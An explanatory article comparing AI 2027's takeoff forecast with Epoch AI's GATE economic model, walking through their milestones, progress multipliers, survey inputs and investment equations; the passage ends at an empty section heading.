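# AI 2027's Takeoff and Epoch AI's GATE Model: Two Quantitative Models of AI Acceleration Compared

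## The two models and the questions they answer

AI 2027's takeoff forecast and Epoch AI's GATE are two quantitative models of what happens as AI systems take over work that people now do. Both appeared in the spring of 2025. The takeoff forecast models research inside a single AI company and gives dates by which AI reaches successively higher levels of ability. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, covers the world economy and gives yearly figures for investment, computing power, automation and output. The takeoff forecast has much faster AI progress, with AI overtaking the best humans at everything within about a year. GATE has slower AI progress but unprecedented world economic growth. Whether these results conflict depends first on what each model measures.

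### Who built them, and what for

AI 2027 is a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean among its creators and says he worked on the writing and publicity and deserves no credit for the forecast. The numbers behind the scenario are in separate documents. Two members of the team, Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher) and Eli Lifland (a forecaster), wrote the one on takeoff.

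Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research work to far exceeding human ability, or the length of that period. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate this length in *Takeoff Forecast*. They start from the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding of AI research as well as the best engineer, only faster and in many copies. They end at superintelligence, an AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. They leave the arrival of the superhuman coder to a separate timelines forecast and assume March 2027, the date in the AI 2027 scenario. A reader who finds that date absurd can still take the reasoning about the interval seriously, but the estimated speed-ups depend on the staff and computing power that a leading company would have around then. Kokotajlo and Lifland divided the estimates between them because they lacked time to make each one twice, and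 they describe the result as closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, released GATE on 21 March 2025. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) describe it as an integrated assessment model, a term best known from climate economics. Such a model links a physical or technical process to an economy and lets each affect the other. Ege Erdil started the project and built the early prototype. Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, refined the economics.

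GATE addresses a dispute over how much AI will increase economic growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe the two extremes of this dispute. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, while others think it plausible that the world economy could grow by more than 30% in a single year. Epoch AI wanted to give both sides a shared set of equations to debate, with the engineering of AI spelled out for economists and the economics for people in AI. It published an interactive version alongside the paper so that users could enter their own assumptions.

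Both models draw on Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which used an economic model to study takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland adapt its treatment of diminishing returns to research, and Erdil and colleagues adapt its way of linking computing power to automation. Epoch AI thanks Kokotajlo for feedback on GATE. Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss GATE in their forecast and explain why they prefer Davidson's setup.

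### Compute, hardware and software

Both models treat AI as a product of computation. The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. "Compute" means a quantity of these operations. Companies use compute for training and inference. Training adjusts the numbers inside a system, sometimes trillions of them, until the system performs well on its training data. Inference is running the finished system on new work.

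A company pays once to train an AI and again each time it runs it. Training produces a set of numbers that the company can copy at will, so a lab that has trained one excellent AI programmer can run as many copies as its chips allow. This is why, in both models, AI can go from being able to do a job to doing it in great numbers without a long pause.

Raw compute is the number of operations performed. How much of it a given sum of money buys depends on hardware efficiency, which rises as chips improve. Erdil and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies commonly use for training. It costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² a year, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations a year.

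Software efficiency is how much useful result one unit of raw compute yields. It rises when researchers find better algorithms, and it has been rising fast. The studies that Erdil and colleagues draw on find that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every 8 to 16 months, depending on the study and the kind of system. GATE sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025. A value of 4 then means that a chip does the work that four such chips did at that date. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

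effective compute = raw compute × software efficiency

A company can double its effective compute by doubling either its chips or its software efficiency. A better algorithm can improve every existing chip almost at once, whereas a better chip design improves only new chips, which take a long time to produce at scale. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, praises its handling of this asymmetry. Kokotajlo and Lifland make the same observation, and for that reason they hold training compute fixed and ask how far software alone could go. Their model is therefore narrower than GATE, which allows both chips and software efficiency to increase.

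Effective compute is a convenient measure, but Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that it uses a single number for both algorithms that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities and algorithms that make new abilities possible. Kokotajlo and Lifland mostly do without it and measure progress by comparing an AI with human researchers: as good as the best coder, as good as the best researcher, far better than the best researcher. Points on one scale don't convert cleanly to points on the other, which makes it hard to plot the two models' curves on one chart.

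### Two feedback loops

A feedback loop is a process whose result affects its own cause, as when interest earns further interest. Both models centre on such a loop. In both, progress also gets harder, because the easy discoveries are made first and each further gain takes more effort than the last. Whether progress speeds up or gradually slows depends on whether the feedback outweighs this growing difficulty.

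AI 2027 models a feedback loop inside the company. As AI improves, it does more of the research, first the coding and later the choice of experiments. This speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which make better AI on the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland make two estimates for each gap between consecutive milestones. The human-only time is how many years human researchers would need to cross the gap without AI help or more training compute. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. If a gap would take people four years and AI made progress ten times faster throughout, the company would cross it in about five months. In the actual forecast, the multiplier rises during the crossing, and a simulation calculates the calendar time. The loop does not include money. The forecast takes the company's chips as given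 and does not track what the company sells or what anyone else earns.

GATE's feedback loop runs through the whole economy. More output leaves more to invest, and investment increases effective compute by buying chips and paying for research into better chips and algorithms. Some of that compute trains systems that can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the rest runs those systems as what Erdil and colleagues call digital workers, which produce more output. An imagined single decision-maker, the social planner, divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximise the value of consumption over time.

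Algorithms improve in both models. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI does the research that improves them. In GATE, the planner pays for that research, so one software advance can speed up the next only if it raises output and the planner spends some of that output on more research.

### The models side by side

| | AI 2027's takeoff forecast | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Takes as given | A superhuman coder in March 2027; no growth in training compute; the authors' estimates of human-only time and progress multipliers | The world economy at the start of 2025; the full-automation requirement (the effective training compute at which AI can do every task in the economy); returns to research; a household's preferences |
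| Computes | Calendar time between milestones, as a range of probabilities | Investment, compute, the share of tasks that AI can do, and output |
| Unit of analysis | One leading company | The world |
| Time step | None stated; a simulation runs from milestone to milestone | One year, typically for 80 years |
| Highest level of capability | Superintelligence | AI that can do every task people do in the economy |
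| Output variable | None | Gross world product |

AI 2027's *Takeoff* forecast estimates a median of about one year from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, with an 80% interval from three months to past the end of the century. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, puts growth in world output during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year.

Strictly speaking, those two statements cannot contradict each other. The Takeoff forecast gives no figure for output, so it is consistent with any growth rate. GATE does not model AI capabilities beyond the ability to do everything people do, so it gives no date for superintelligence. Both models cover the period from the automation of AI research to the automation of all work, but even there they are hard to match up. GATE ranks tasks by how much compute it takes to automate them, and Epoch AI declines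 to specify which tasks come early in the ranking, so the superhuman coder has no definite place on GATE's scale. It might be near the bottom, if coding turns out to be among the easier things to automate, or considerably higher.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI companies to automate their own research early because the companies have a strong incentive to, the data are easy to get, and the work is cognitive. They contrast this with the view of Erdil and his Epoch colleague Matthew Barnett that AI research needs such a broad set of abilities that it may be automated after labour in general. GATE's equations do not settle which view is right.

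### What the authors claim for their numbers

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast what they thought likely, with wide margins. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. Epoch AI says in GATE's documentation that the results are not a forecast by the organisation as a whole. It explains that they hold only under the model's assumptions and are more useful for broad patterns than for particular quantities, and it expects the model to predict poorly near full automation and beyond. Potlogea and Ho go further and call the first few years of growth under the default settings far too aggressive to be plausible.

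This affects what counts as evidence against each model. A decade between superhuman coders and superintelligence would count against Kokotajlo and Lifland's median, though it would still fall inside their interval. If the world economy grows 3% in 2027, Epoch AI can fairly say that it expected GATE's default path to miss. Epoch AI does stand behind the qualitative finding that growth accelerates sharply well before AI can do everything, but a single year's figure tests that finding much less directly.

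Kokotajlo and Lifland have since replaced their April 2025 forecast. On 31 December 2025 they pointed readers to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which models timelines and takeoff together and puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier work did. The April forecast, however, is the one in which they explain where they differ from GATE.

GATE appears not to have changed since Epoch AI released it. Erdil and colleagues planned regular updates, and Epoch AI announced that it would publish a technical paper on the model's predictions. But in their June 2025 post, Potlogea and Ho interpret simulations that use the original default parameters, and Epoch AI's online documentation still accompanies the March 2025 paper and mentions no later version.

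## How AI 2027 gets from automated coding to superintelligence in a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path from the superhuman coder to superintelligence into three steps. Their median estimates of how long these would take humans alone are roughly 4, 19 and 95 years. Their progress multipliers reduce this total of more than a century to about a year, so the forecast is only as reliable as their estimates of these times and the multipliers.

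### The four milestones

Under AI 2027's definition of a superhuman coder, the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. Each agent would, on average, finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, though it need not "think" 30 times as fast. These tasks cover building and running experiments, but people still decide which experiments are worth running.

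Filan (2026) interviewed Lifland about the forecast in episode 50 of his podcast AXRP. To illustrate the milestone, Lifland said to imagine copying every human coder at the company 30 times and speeding up all the copies 30-fold. The company would be indifferent between that workforce and the AI.

A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, and meets the same standard of speed and number. That job includes choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, a skill called research taste.

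Superintelligent AI researchers are still fast and numerous, but they are also far more skilled. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure their skill against the spread among the company's own staff. The AI must be twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, measured in doublings of skill. If the best researcher is three times as good as the median, the AI must be nine times as good as the best.

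Superintelligence extends this standard to every cognitive task. The comparison is now with professionals across a whole field, whose median skill is lower than that of an elite company's staff.

AI 2027's takeoff forecast starts in 2027. The *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives a superhuman coder a substantial chance of arriving that year, but Lifland told Filan that his own median was 2030.

### How long people would need

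Kokotajlo and Lifland also hold the company's staff and chip supply fixed when they estimate the human-only times, so progress toward the next milestone can come only from better algorithms and data.

For the first step, they consider four cases:

- There is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one, because the two jobs turn out to need the same skills. The step then takes no time.
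- There is a 25% chance that the AI lacks only the right training environments, meaning the practice tasks on which a company trains it, and that these cost no more compute than the coder's did. People would need about 2 years.
- There is a 30% chance that the new environments need much more compute, for example because whole teams of agents have to practise on long research projects. With compute fixed, the company has to wait for more efficient algorithms, which takes about 5 years.
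- There is a 30% chance that a scientific problem stands in the way, such as learning from far fewer examples. They again guess about 5 years. They expect years rather than decades because AI researchers overcame many similar barriers in the preceding decade, for example in systems that play games.

AI 2027 summarises the last three cases with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. All of these figures are based on judgement.

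The second step uses a formula for diminishing returns. It assumes that every doubling of all the research effort so far multiplies the value of the AI's labour by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the total effort at 10 research-years by the time AI matches the company's median researcher. They allow 5 more to match the best one, which brings the total to 15, or 1.5 times as much. The superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best as the best is above the median, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more:

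15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

The answer is very sensitive to the figure of 5 years for getting from the median researcher to the best. If people needed 10 years, the same formula would give 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow anything from 1 to 25 years, so their 80% interval for the second step runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same formula for the last step, so they need to estimate only the size of the jump. They guess that getting far above the best AI researcher in the whole field takes a little less than a repeat of the second step, and that extending this ability to all other cognitive work adds about half as much again. Their estimate for the total is 1.5 times the second step, with a range from 0.3 to 7.5. The simulated median is 95 years, and the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million. They think the upper end is probably too high, though they find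 it conceivable that software progress on fixed hardware would nearly stop before superintelligence.

### Why coding 100 times faster gives a multiplier of five

By definition, a superhuman coder is at least 30 times faster than the best human coder. There are also 30 times as many superhuman coders as researchers, and each is as good as the best human coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimate that coding as a whole goes about 100 times faster.

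Coding is one part of the research cycle. Researchers also think of experiments, wait for them to run, argue about the results and decide what to try next. If coding took up half of the cycle, making it instantaneous would only double the pace. Saved time alone would make research five times faster only if coding took up four-fifths of the cycle.

Kokotajlo and Lifland instead get most of their gain by considering how a company with almost unlimited coding labour could get more out of its chips. Their largest factor is flexible prioritisation, which means giving all the compute to the most valuable project for a while. Today a company splits its compute among many teams, partly because each team spends so long writing code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that moving a team from 20% of the compute to all of it would make the team only about 1.5 times as fast, with the chips often idle or doing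 something unimportant. If writing code took almost no time, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one ended, and the same move could make it about five times as fast. They estimate that flexible prioritisation gives an overall benefit of 1.5 to 3 times.

Three smaller gains multiply this. Teams can find ways to run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times). They can waste less compute, because the AIs check for bugs beforehand and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times). They can also test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times). Against this, the AIs are copies of one another and share blind spots, which multiplies the pace by 0.8 to 1. Multiplying the middle of each range gives:

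2.1 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own calculation also gives 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, but they use 5, which they call "just a guess". They note that the number could be higher because a superhuman coder would help somewhat with choosing experiments too. But extending the same method to the superhuman researcher gives a result they don't believe, which is a reason to lower it.

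### The higher multipliers

That unbelievable result is 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland set it aside for two other estimates, both of which use surveys.

One estimate starts with the company's present staff, each sped up 30 times. These researchers would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, partly from informal polls, that this would cut their pace to 22% of what it could be, leaving a multiplier of 7. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies this by 3, a figure they estimated by brainstorming what the extra labour could do. Raising everyone to the level of the best multiplies it by another 2.5. Finally, they reduce the result to 26 to account for lack of diversity, an adjustment they describe as a wild guess.

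The 2.5 figure comes from a small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being as good as the median. The median of the eight answers was 6.25. Because a real company's staff falls between those two extremes, they took the square root, which is 2.5.

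For the other estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. It asked how fast AI would progress if 30 AI copies of each employee worked at 30 times the speed. The answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the present pace and centred on 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the survey asked about all AI progress, and they estimate that about half of that progress comes from training compute. They then applied the same factor of 2.5 and got 24. The two estimates agree closely, but they share that factor and both draw on very few people.

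The multiplier of 250 is based on the same eight respondents' estimate that research taste alone makes a company of the best people 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best, and 3.25² is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland extend this by 1.25 jumps, which would give a further factor of about 18, but they reduce it to 8 because they expect returns to fall.

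| Milestone | Multiplier | Basis | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | Breakdown into guessed factors | 15% chance of zero; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | Judgement, case by case |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | Small surveys, adjusted by judgement | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | Formula with judged inputs |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | Survey of eight people | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | Same formula, with a judged size of jump |
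| Superintelligence | 2,000 | Judgement | None | None |

### The simulation and its median case

During each step the multiplier rises from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. A footnote in the *Takeoff Forecast* describes this interpolation as exponential, but the main text has the multiplier changing "over time", which could mean that it grows steadily with the calendar or steadily with the work done. The code for AI 2027's separate timelines simulation contains a rule of the same kind, and there it goes by work done. If M1 is the multiplier at the start of a step and M2 the multiplier at the end, then after a fraction f of the work

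multiplier = M1 × (M2/M1)^f

Each small piece of work takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that moment. Adding up all the pieces of a step whose human-only time is H gives

calendar time = (H/M1) × (1 − M1/M2) / ln(M2/M1)

The first factor is how long the step would take if the multiplier stayed at its starting value. The rest accounts for the multiplier's rise, which shortens the step to between 39% and 50% of that time.

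| Step | H | Multiplier | Calendar time by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The steps take about 0.85 years in total, or ten months. Each step would take humans alone much longer than the one before, but it takes the company less time because the multiplier grows faster than the difficulty.

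The first row differs from the published figure because the 4-year median excludes the 15% chance that the step takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median to about 3.4 years of human work, or 0.34 calendar years. The published 90th percentile for this step, 0.95 years, is a check on the interpolation rule. The formula above gives 0.96 years, while a multiplier that grew steadily with calendar time would give 0.77.

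Kokotajlo and Lifland's upper bound of 56 years for the second step fails the same kind of check, because they also give 2034 as the upper bound for the date on which that step ends. The formula converts 380 human-only years into 5.9 calendar years, so the 56 is probably a typo for 5.6.

The simulation varies the human-only times but not the multipliers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute to lack of time. The published intervals are therefore too narrow by their own estimates, since they thought the multiplier of 25 could be anywhere from about 8 to 139. Halving all four multipliers would double every calendar time and raise the median case to 1.7 years.

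Lifland told Filan that the key simplification was to hold compute fixed. A real company would probably keep buying chips during the year, so the forecast is conservative in that respect.

### Why the medians do not add up

The three published medians add up to 0.76 years, which would put superintelligence in December 2027, but the published median date is April 2028, thirteen months after the start.

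Both can be right, because the median time for a series of steps can be longer than the sum of the steps' medians. Suppose two independent steps each have a 60% chance of taking a month and a 40% chance of taking ten years. Each step's median is a month, but both steps go quickly only 36% of the time, so the median for the pair is just over ten years. When several steps each usually go fast but might go very slowly, there is a good chance that at least one will be slow. Medians would add exactly only if a slow first step always came with equally slow later ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland link the steps, but not that tightly.

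Lifland gave Filan a more recent example. His median dates for fully automated coding and for AI that outperforms top human experts at practically everything are about three years apart, but his median estimate of the time between the two is about 1.25 years.

The long tails also explain why the median can be one year while the interval runs past 2100. If the last step required a million years of human research, it would take 500 years even at 2,000 times human speed.

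| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

The scenario reaches superintelligence four months before the forecast's median date. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that they kept adjusting the forecast after settling the plot, and that they find the scenario's dates nearly as plausible as their medians. Lifland told Filan that changing the story's takeoff speed would have required a lot of rewriting.

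Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch about the first two steps. The forecasters' median for the first was 0.55 years. They estimated that people would need 11.5 years for the second, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but they expected it to take a full calendar year, so they evidently expected much less acceleration from AI. Only four forecasters answered the first question and three answered the second.

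### Objections to the inputs

*When Decades Become Days*, an analysis of AI 2027 on the blog Second Thoughts, questions the fivefold multiplier. Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and progress also depends on compute and data, so if AI made the staff five times as productive, progress would speed up by much less than fivefold. According to the blog, a fivefold gain would require AI to automate well over 80% of AI research or to bring some other advantage, such as better research taste.

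Amdahl's law, a general form of this argument, holds that the parts of a process that nobody speeds up limit the speed of the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better choices can get around this limit, since an AI that picks experiments twice as valuable doubles progress even if every experiment takes as long as before. This is a good defence of the figures of 25 and 250. It is a weaker defence of the 5, because a superhuman coder, as defined, need not choose experiments better than people do. The 5 depends mainly on the claim that plentiful code lets a company get several times more out of each chip, and they give reasons for this claim but no measurements.

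The first multiplier has a fairly small effect on the length of the takeoff. Cutting it from 5 to 2 and leaving the others alone lengthens the first step by four months, from 0.40 to 0.73 years. The later multipliers can matter far more. If the multiplier stopped rising at 25, the last two steps would take about 4.6 years and the whole takeoff about 5. If it stopped at 250, the takeoff would take just under 1.1 years. The forecast of a fast takeoff therefore depends heavily on AI becoming much better than the best people at choosing experiments.

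Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that there is plenty of room for research taste to improve beyond the human range. Within a leading company, the best researchers seem to have about three times the research taste of the median researcher, who is in turn far better than most people in the field. They see no sign of a ceiling near the top of the human range and think it would be a strange coincidence if the best person alive had reached one. They call this reasoning highly speculative, comparing themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea until he can no longer stand and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

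Second Thoughts also objects that all of this has to happen inside the lab. The blog's example is Waymo, which has spent many years improving its self-driving cars by watching what happens on real roads. When Waymo rented a parking lot in San Francisco for idle cars, the cars unexpectedly honked at one another in the middle of the night. An AI that becomes superhuman at biology or business within months will have had little chance to learn from real experiments or customers.

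According to Second Thoughts, Lifland answers that the judgement an AI learns on large coding projects, such as noticing that an approach is failing, will carry over to other work. The half-jump that the forecast allows for getting from AI research to everything else reflects the same assumption, and it may be too small. The simulation divides all the remaining work by a multiplier of 250 or more, but faster research does not shorten a six-month field trial. If superintelligence needs even one such trial, the last step would take at least six months rather than two.

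Lifland considers the human-only times the weakest part of the method. He told Filan that it is hard to know how to ask anyone for these estimates, so Kokotajlo supplied some and Lifland roughly extrapolated the rest. But he defends dividing those times by the multipliers. AI 2027's separate timelines forecast wrongly assumed that AI which doubles the speed of research also doubles the rate of progress from then on, ignoring that further discoveries get harder. The takeoff forecast avoids that mistake because it compares how long people and AI would take to do the same work, so both face the same difficulties.

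In their December 2025 disclaimer, Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this reliance on intuition as unavoidable. That is a fair reason to make a forecast of this kind, but it gives readers with different intuitions no strong reason to adopt Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

### The pace of events so far

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, an assessment of its own scenario. It found that progress on quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The team estimated the actual pace relative to the scenario for each prediction, then averaged within and across categories such as compute and revenue. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team prefers the 65% figure because 7 of the 15 predictions are about compute, which it considers less central.

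Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions were on pace. One exception was the gap between the leading American companies, which was at most about two months, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

The grade for how much AI speeds up research was only 17%. This grade bears most directly on takeoff, but it is hard to interpret. A team member, replying to a reader on Second Thoughts, attributed the low figure mostly to a changed view of the absolute speed-up, and less to slow growth since. AI Futures Project explains that AI 2027 came out before a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. The team now thinks its starting estimate was too high and that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for early 2025.

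If events kept to 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 takeoff would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* shifts this range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because the team expects companies to add compute and staff more slowly in the coming years.

These grades cover progress toward automated coding, so they provide little direct evidence about the year that follows it. But Lifland told Filan that if automating coding takes more compute and better algorithms than he expected, the later milestones probably do too. His median for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is now two years, and he gives a 20% chance that it takes more than about ten. Kokotajlo's median is still about one year. Both now count from an AI that can replace the company's human coders, a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder, which must also be 30 times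 as fast and as numerous. In August 2026 the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

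## How GATE decides investment and builds up compute

The stock of chips is fixed in AI 2027's takeoff. In GATE, it grows with the share of world output invested in it, and the social planner sets that share knowing in advance what AI will be able to do. The planner spends far more on AI than anyone has in reality, but fast expansion is so expensive that the extra money buys much less compute than one might expect.

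### What the planner maximises

Each year the planner divides the world's output among five uses: consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, compute hardware, research into better chips, and research into better software. The planner also decides how much compute goes to training AI and how much to running it. The aim is to make the following quantity, added up over all future years, as large as possible:

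e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here t is the number of years since the start of 2025, c is consumption per person, and g is population growth, which GATE sets at 0.25% a year. The second factor is utility, economists' measure of how well off consumption makes people.

The discount rate, β, is 5% a year, so the planner weights utility a year from now about 95% as much as utility today, and utility 14 years from now about half as much.

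The other parameter, η, is called risk aversion, although nothing is risky in GATE's default version. In that version, it sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to people who consume twice as much. This makes the planner reluctant to cut people's consumption today to benefit much richer people later.

Together the two parameters determine the return that an investment has to earn, which economists call the Ramsey rule:

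required return = β + η × growth rate of consumption per person

With consumption growing at 3% a year, the planner requires a return of about 9%. If AI instead made people ten times richer within ten years, a dollar would have to return about $46 at the end of the decade to be worth investing now.

The planner still invests enormous sums because the expected returns are even larger. Potlogea and Ho point out that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and that AI would capture much of this under full automation. Reaching full automation even a year sooner could be worth trillions.

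GATE's 5% discount rate, β, probably makes the planner too impatient. Epoch AI bases it on the 3% to 7% consumption discount rates that developed countries use, which normally already allow for people getting richer. GATE applies the 5% to utility and then allows for people getting richer again through η. A lower β would raise the planner's investment further.

By default the planner has perfect foresight. At the start of 2025 it already knows that AI can eventually do every task, how much compute each task takes and how quickly research will improve chips and software. Epoch AI reports 80 years of results but optimises over 160, because a planner with no future beyond the last year would have no reason to invest in that year. With five free choices a year, that makes about 800 numbers to set. The equations are too complex to solve by hand, so a computer starts with a guess at every number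 and repeatedly adjusts them all until total utility stops rising. Because the numbers are set together, the choices for 2025 take into account automation that may be decades away.

### What it costs to double the stock of compute

GATE measures the world's compute stock, Q, by the operations it can perform in a year. The stock changes as follows:

change in Q per year = I_q × H − 0.3 × Q

H is hardware efficiency, the number of operations a dollar of chips can perform in a year, and I_q is the value of new chips at list price. The last term is depreciation. Each year 30% of the stock wears out, compared with 6.5% of ordinary capital.

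The 30% depreciation rate comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. Its 18,688 graphics processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. The replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, so the rate may be too high for newer chips if depreciation only counts breakdowns. But *GATE* also justifies fast depreciation on the grounds that better chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

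Chips cost more when the planner wants many of them at once. These adjustment costs represent the difficulty of expanding a supply chain that needs new factories, specialised chemicals and some of the most complex machines in the world. The planner pays

I_Q = Q/(χaH) × [(1 + a × I_q × H/Q)^χ − 1]

for chips with a list price of I_q. The exponent χ is 4, and the timescale a is two years. The formula is easier to read if x stands for the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. With the default values,

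price paid / list price = [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / (8x)

When x is close to zero, this ratio is close to 1. It then climbs steeply.

Suppose the planner has a stock of chips worth $100 billion at list price and wants to double it in a year. GATE works in yearly steps, so the planner has to add $100 billion of chips and replace the $30 billion that wear out. That makes x equal to 1.3, and the planner pays 16 times the list price, or about $2.1 trillion. Spreading the doubling over five years, with chips no better than before, costs about $1 trillion in total, less than half as much, even though the planner has to replace five years' worth of worn-out chips.

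| Growth of the stock in a year | New compute as a share of the stock | Price paid relative to list price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.3 times |
| 15% (doubles in five years) | 45% | 3.3 times |
| 50% | 80% | 7 times |
| 100% | 130% | 16 times |
| 200% | 230% | 53 times |

Oddly, the planner in the first row pays more than twice the list price just to replace worn-out chips, because the formula applies to all purchases, not only those that enlarge the stock.

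Epoch AI has some evidence for the two-year timescale from a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. They took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent of 4 is a judgement. Economists commonly use an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital, and Epoch AI assumed that compute is substantially harder to expand, with an exponent from 3 to 5. Within that range, doubling the stock of compute in a year costs 6 to 46 times the list price, compared with about 1.5 times for ordinary capital.

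Epoch AI's documentation gives an example of the quadratic version with a one-year timescale, in which a planner who invests an amount equal to the stock's value in one year loses around 70% of the money to adjustment costs. But the formula gives a loss of 27%, so the 70% is probably the share left after those costs.

GATE's default starting stock of compute is about 10²⁸ operations a year, which would cost $10 billion at list price. Doubling it in a year would cost about $209 billion, close to the $200 billion that Epoch AI estimates the major AI firms spent in 2024. The defaults therefore imply that such spending roughly doubles the stock each year, which is about how fast the real stock has been growing.

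### Why better chips help only new purchases

The planner can also spend on research that raises hardware efficiency. GATE's equation is

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × ceiling factor

R is yearly spending on hardware research, which starts at about $100 billion. The constant θ makes chip efficiency start out growing at its recent rate of 27.5% a year, which doubles it every two and a half years.

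The research exponent λ is 0.14, so extra research spending raises the growth rate only a little. Doubling the budget raises it from 27.5% to about 30%, and a tenfold increase raises it to 38%. Epoch AI started from 0.4, an estimate of what extra researchers contributed to the chess program Stockfish, and multiplied it by 0.35 because research labour does not grow in proportion to research spending.

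The fishing-out exponent φ makes progress harder as chips improve, but its effect is small. The documentation sets λ/φ at 5.2, which implies a φ of 0.027. *GATE* instead lists 0.077, apparently from dividing 0.4 rather than 0.14 by 5.2. A tenfold improvement in chips slows further progress by 6% with the lower value and 16% with the higher.

The ceiling has a larger effect. Epoch AI estimates that today's kind of chip could become at most 100,000 times as efficient. The growth rate is proportional to how many of those five orders of magnitude remain, so each tenfold improvement lowers it by a fifth of its original value.

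Software efficiency follows an equation of the same form, but it improves the whole compute stock, while hardware efficiency improves only newly bought chips. Suppose the planner keeps a stock of 100 units steady by replacing 30 a year. If software efficiency doubles, all 100 units do twice as much useful work, and effective compute rises to 200. If hardware efficiency doubles instead, the 70 old units that survive the year are unchanged, and the money that bought 30 new units now buys at most 60, for a total of at most 130. Effective compute approaches 200 only as the remaining old chips wear out.

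Adjustment costs slow this down further. In the formula, H always multiplies the money spent, so chips that are twice as good have the same effect as twice the budget. If the budget stays the same, the planner in this example gets 43 units of new compute rather than 60. When the stock is already doubling every year, chips that are twice as good yield only 26% more new compute. A real chip factory that switched to a design twice as good could produce nearly twice the computing power without building anything. GATE therefore probably underestimates how much better chips help during a rapid expansion.

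### Where AI 2027 gets its chips

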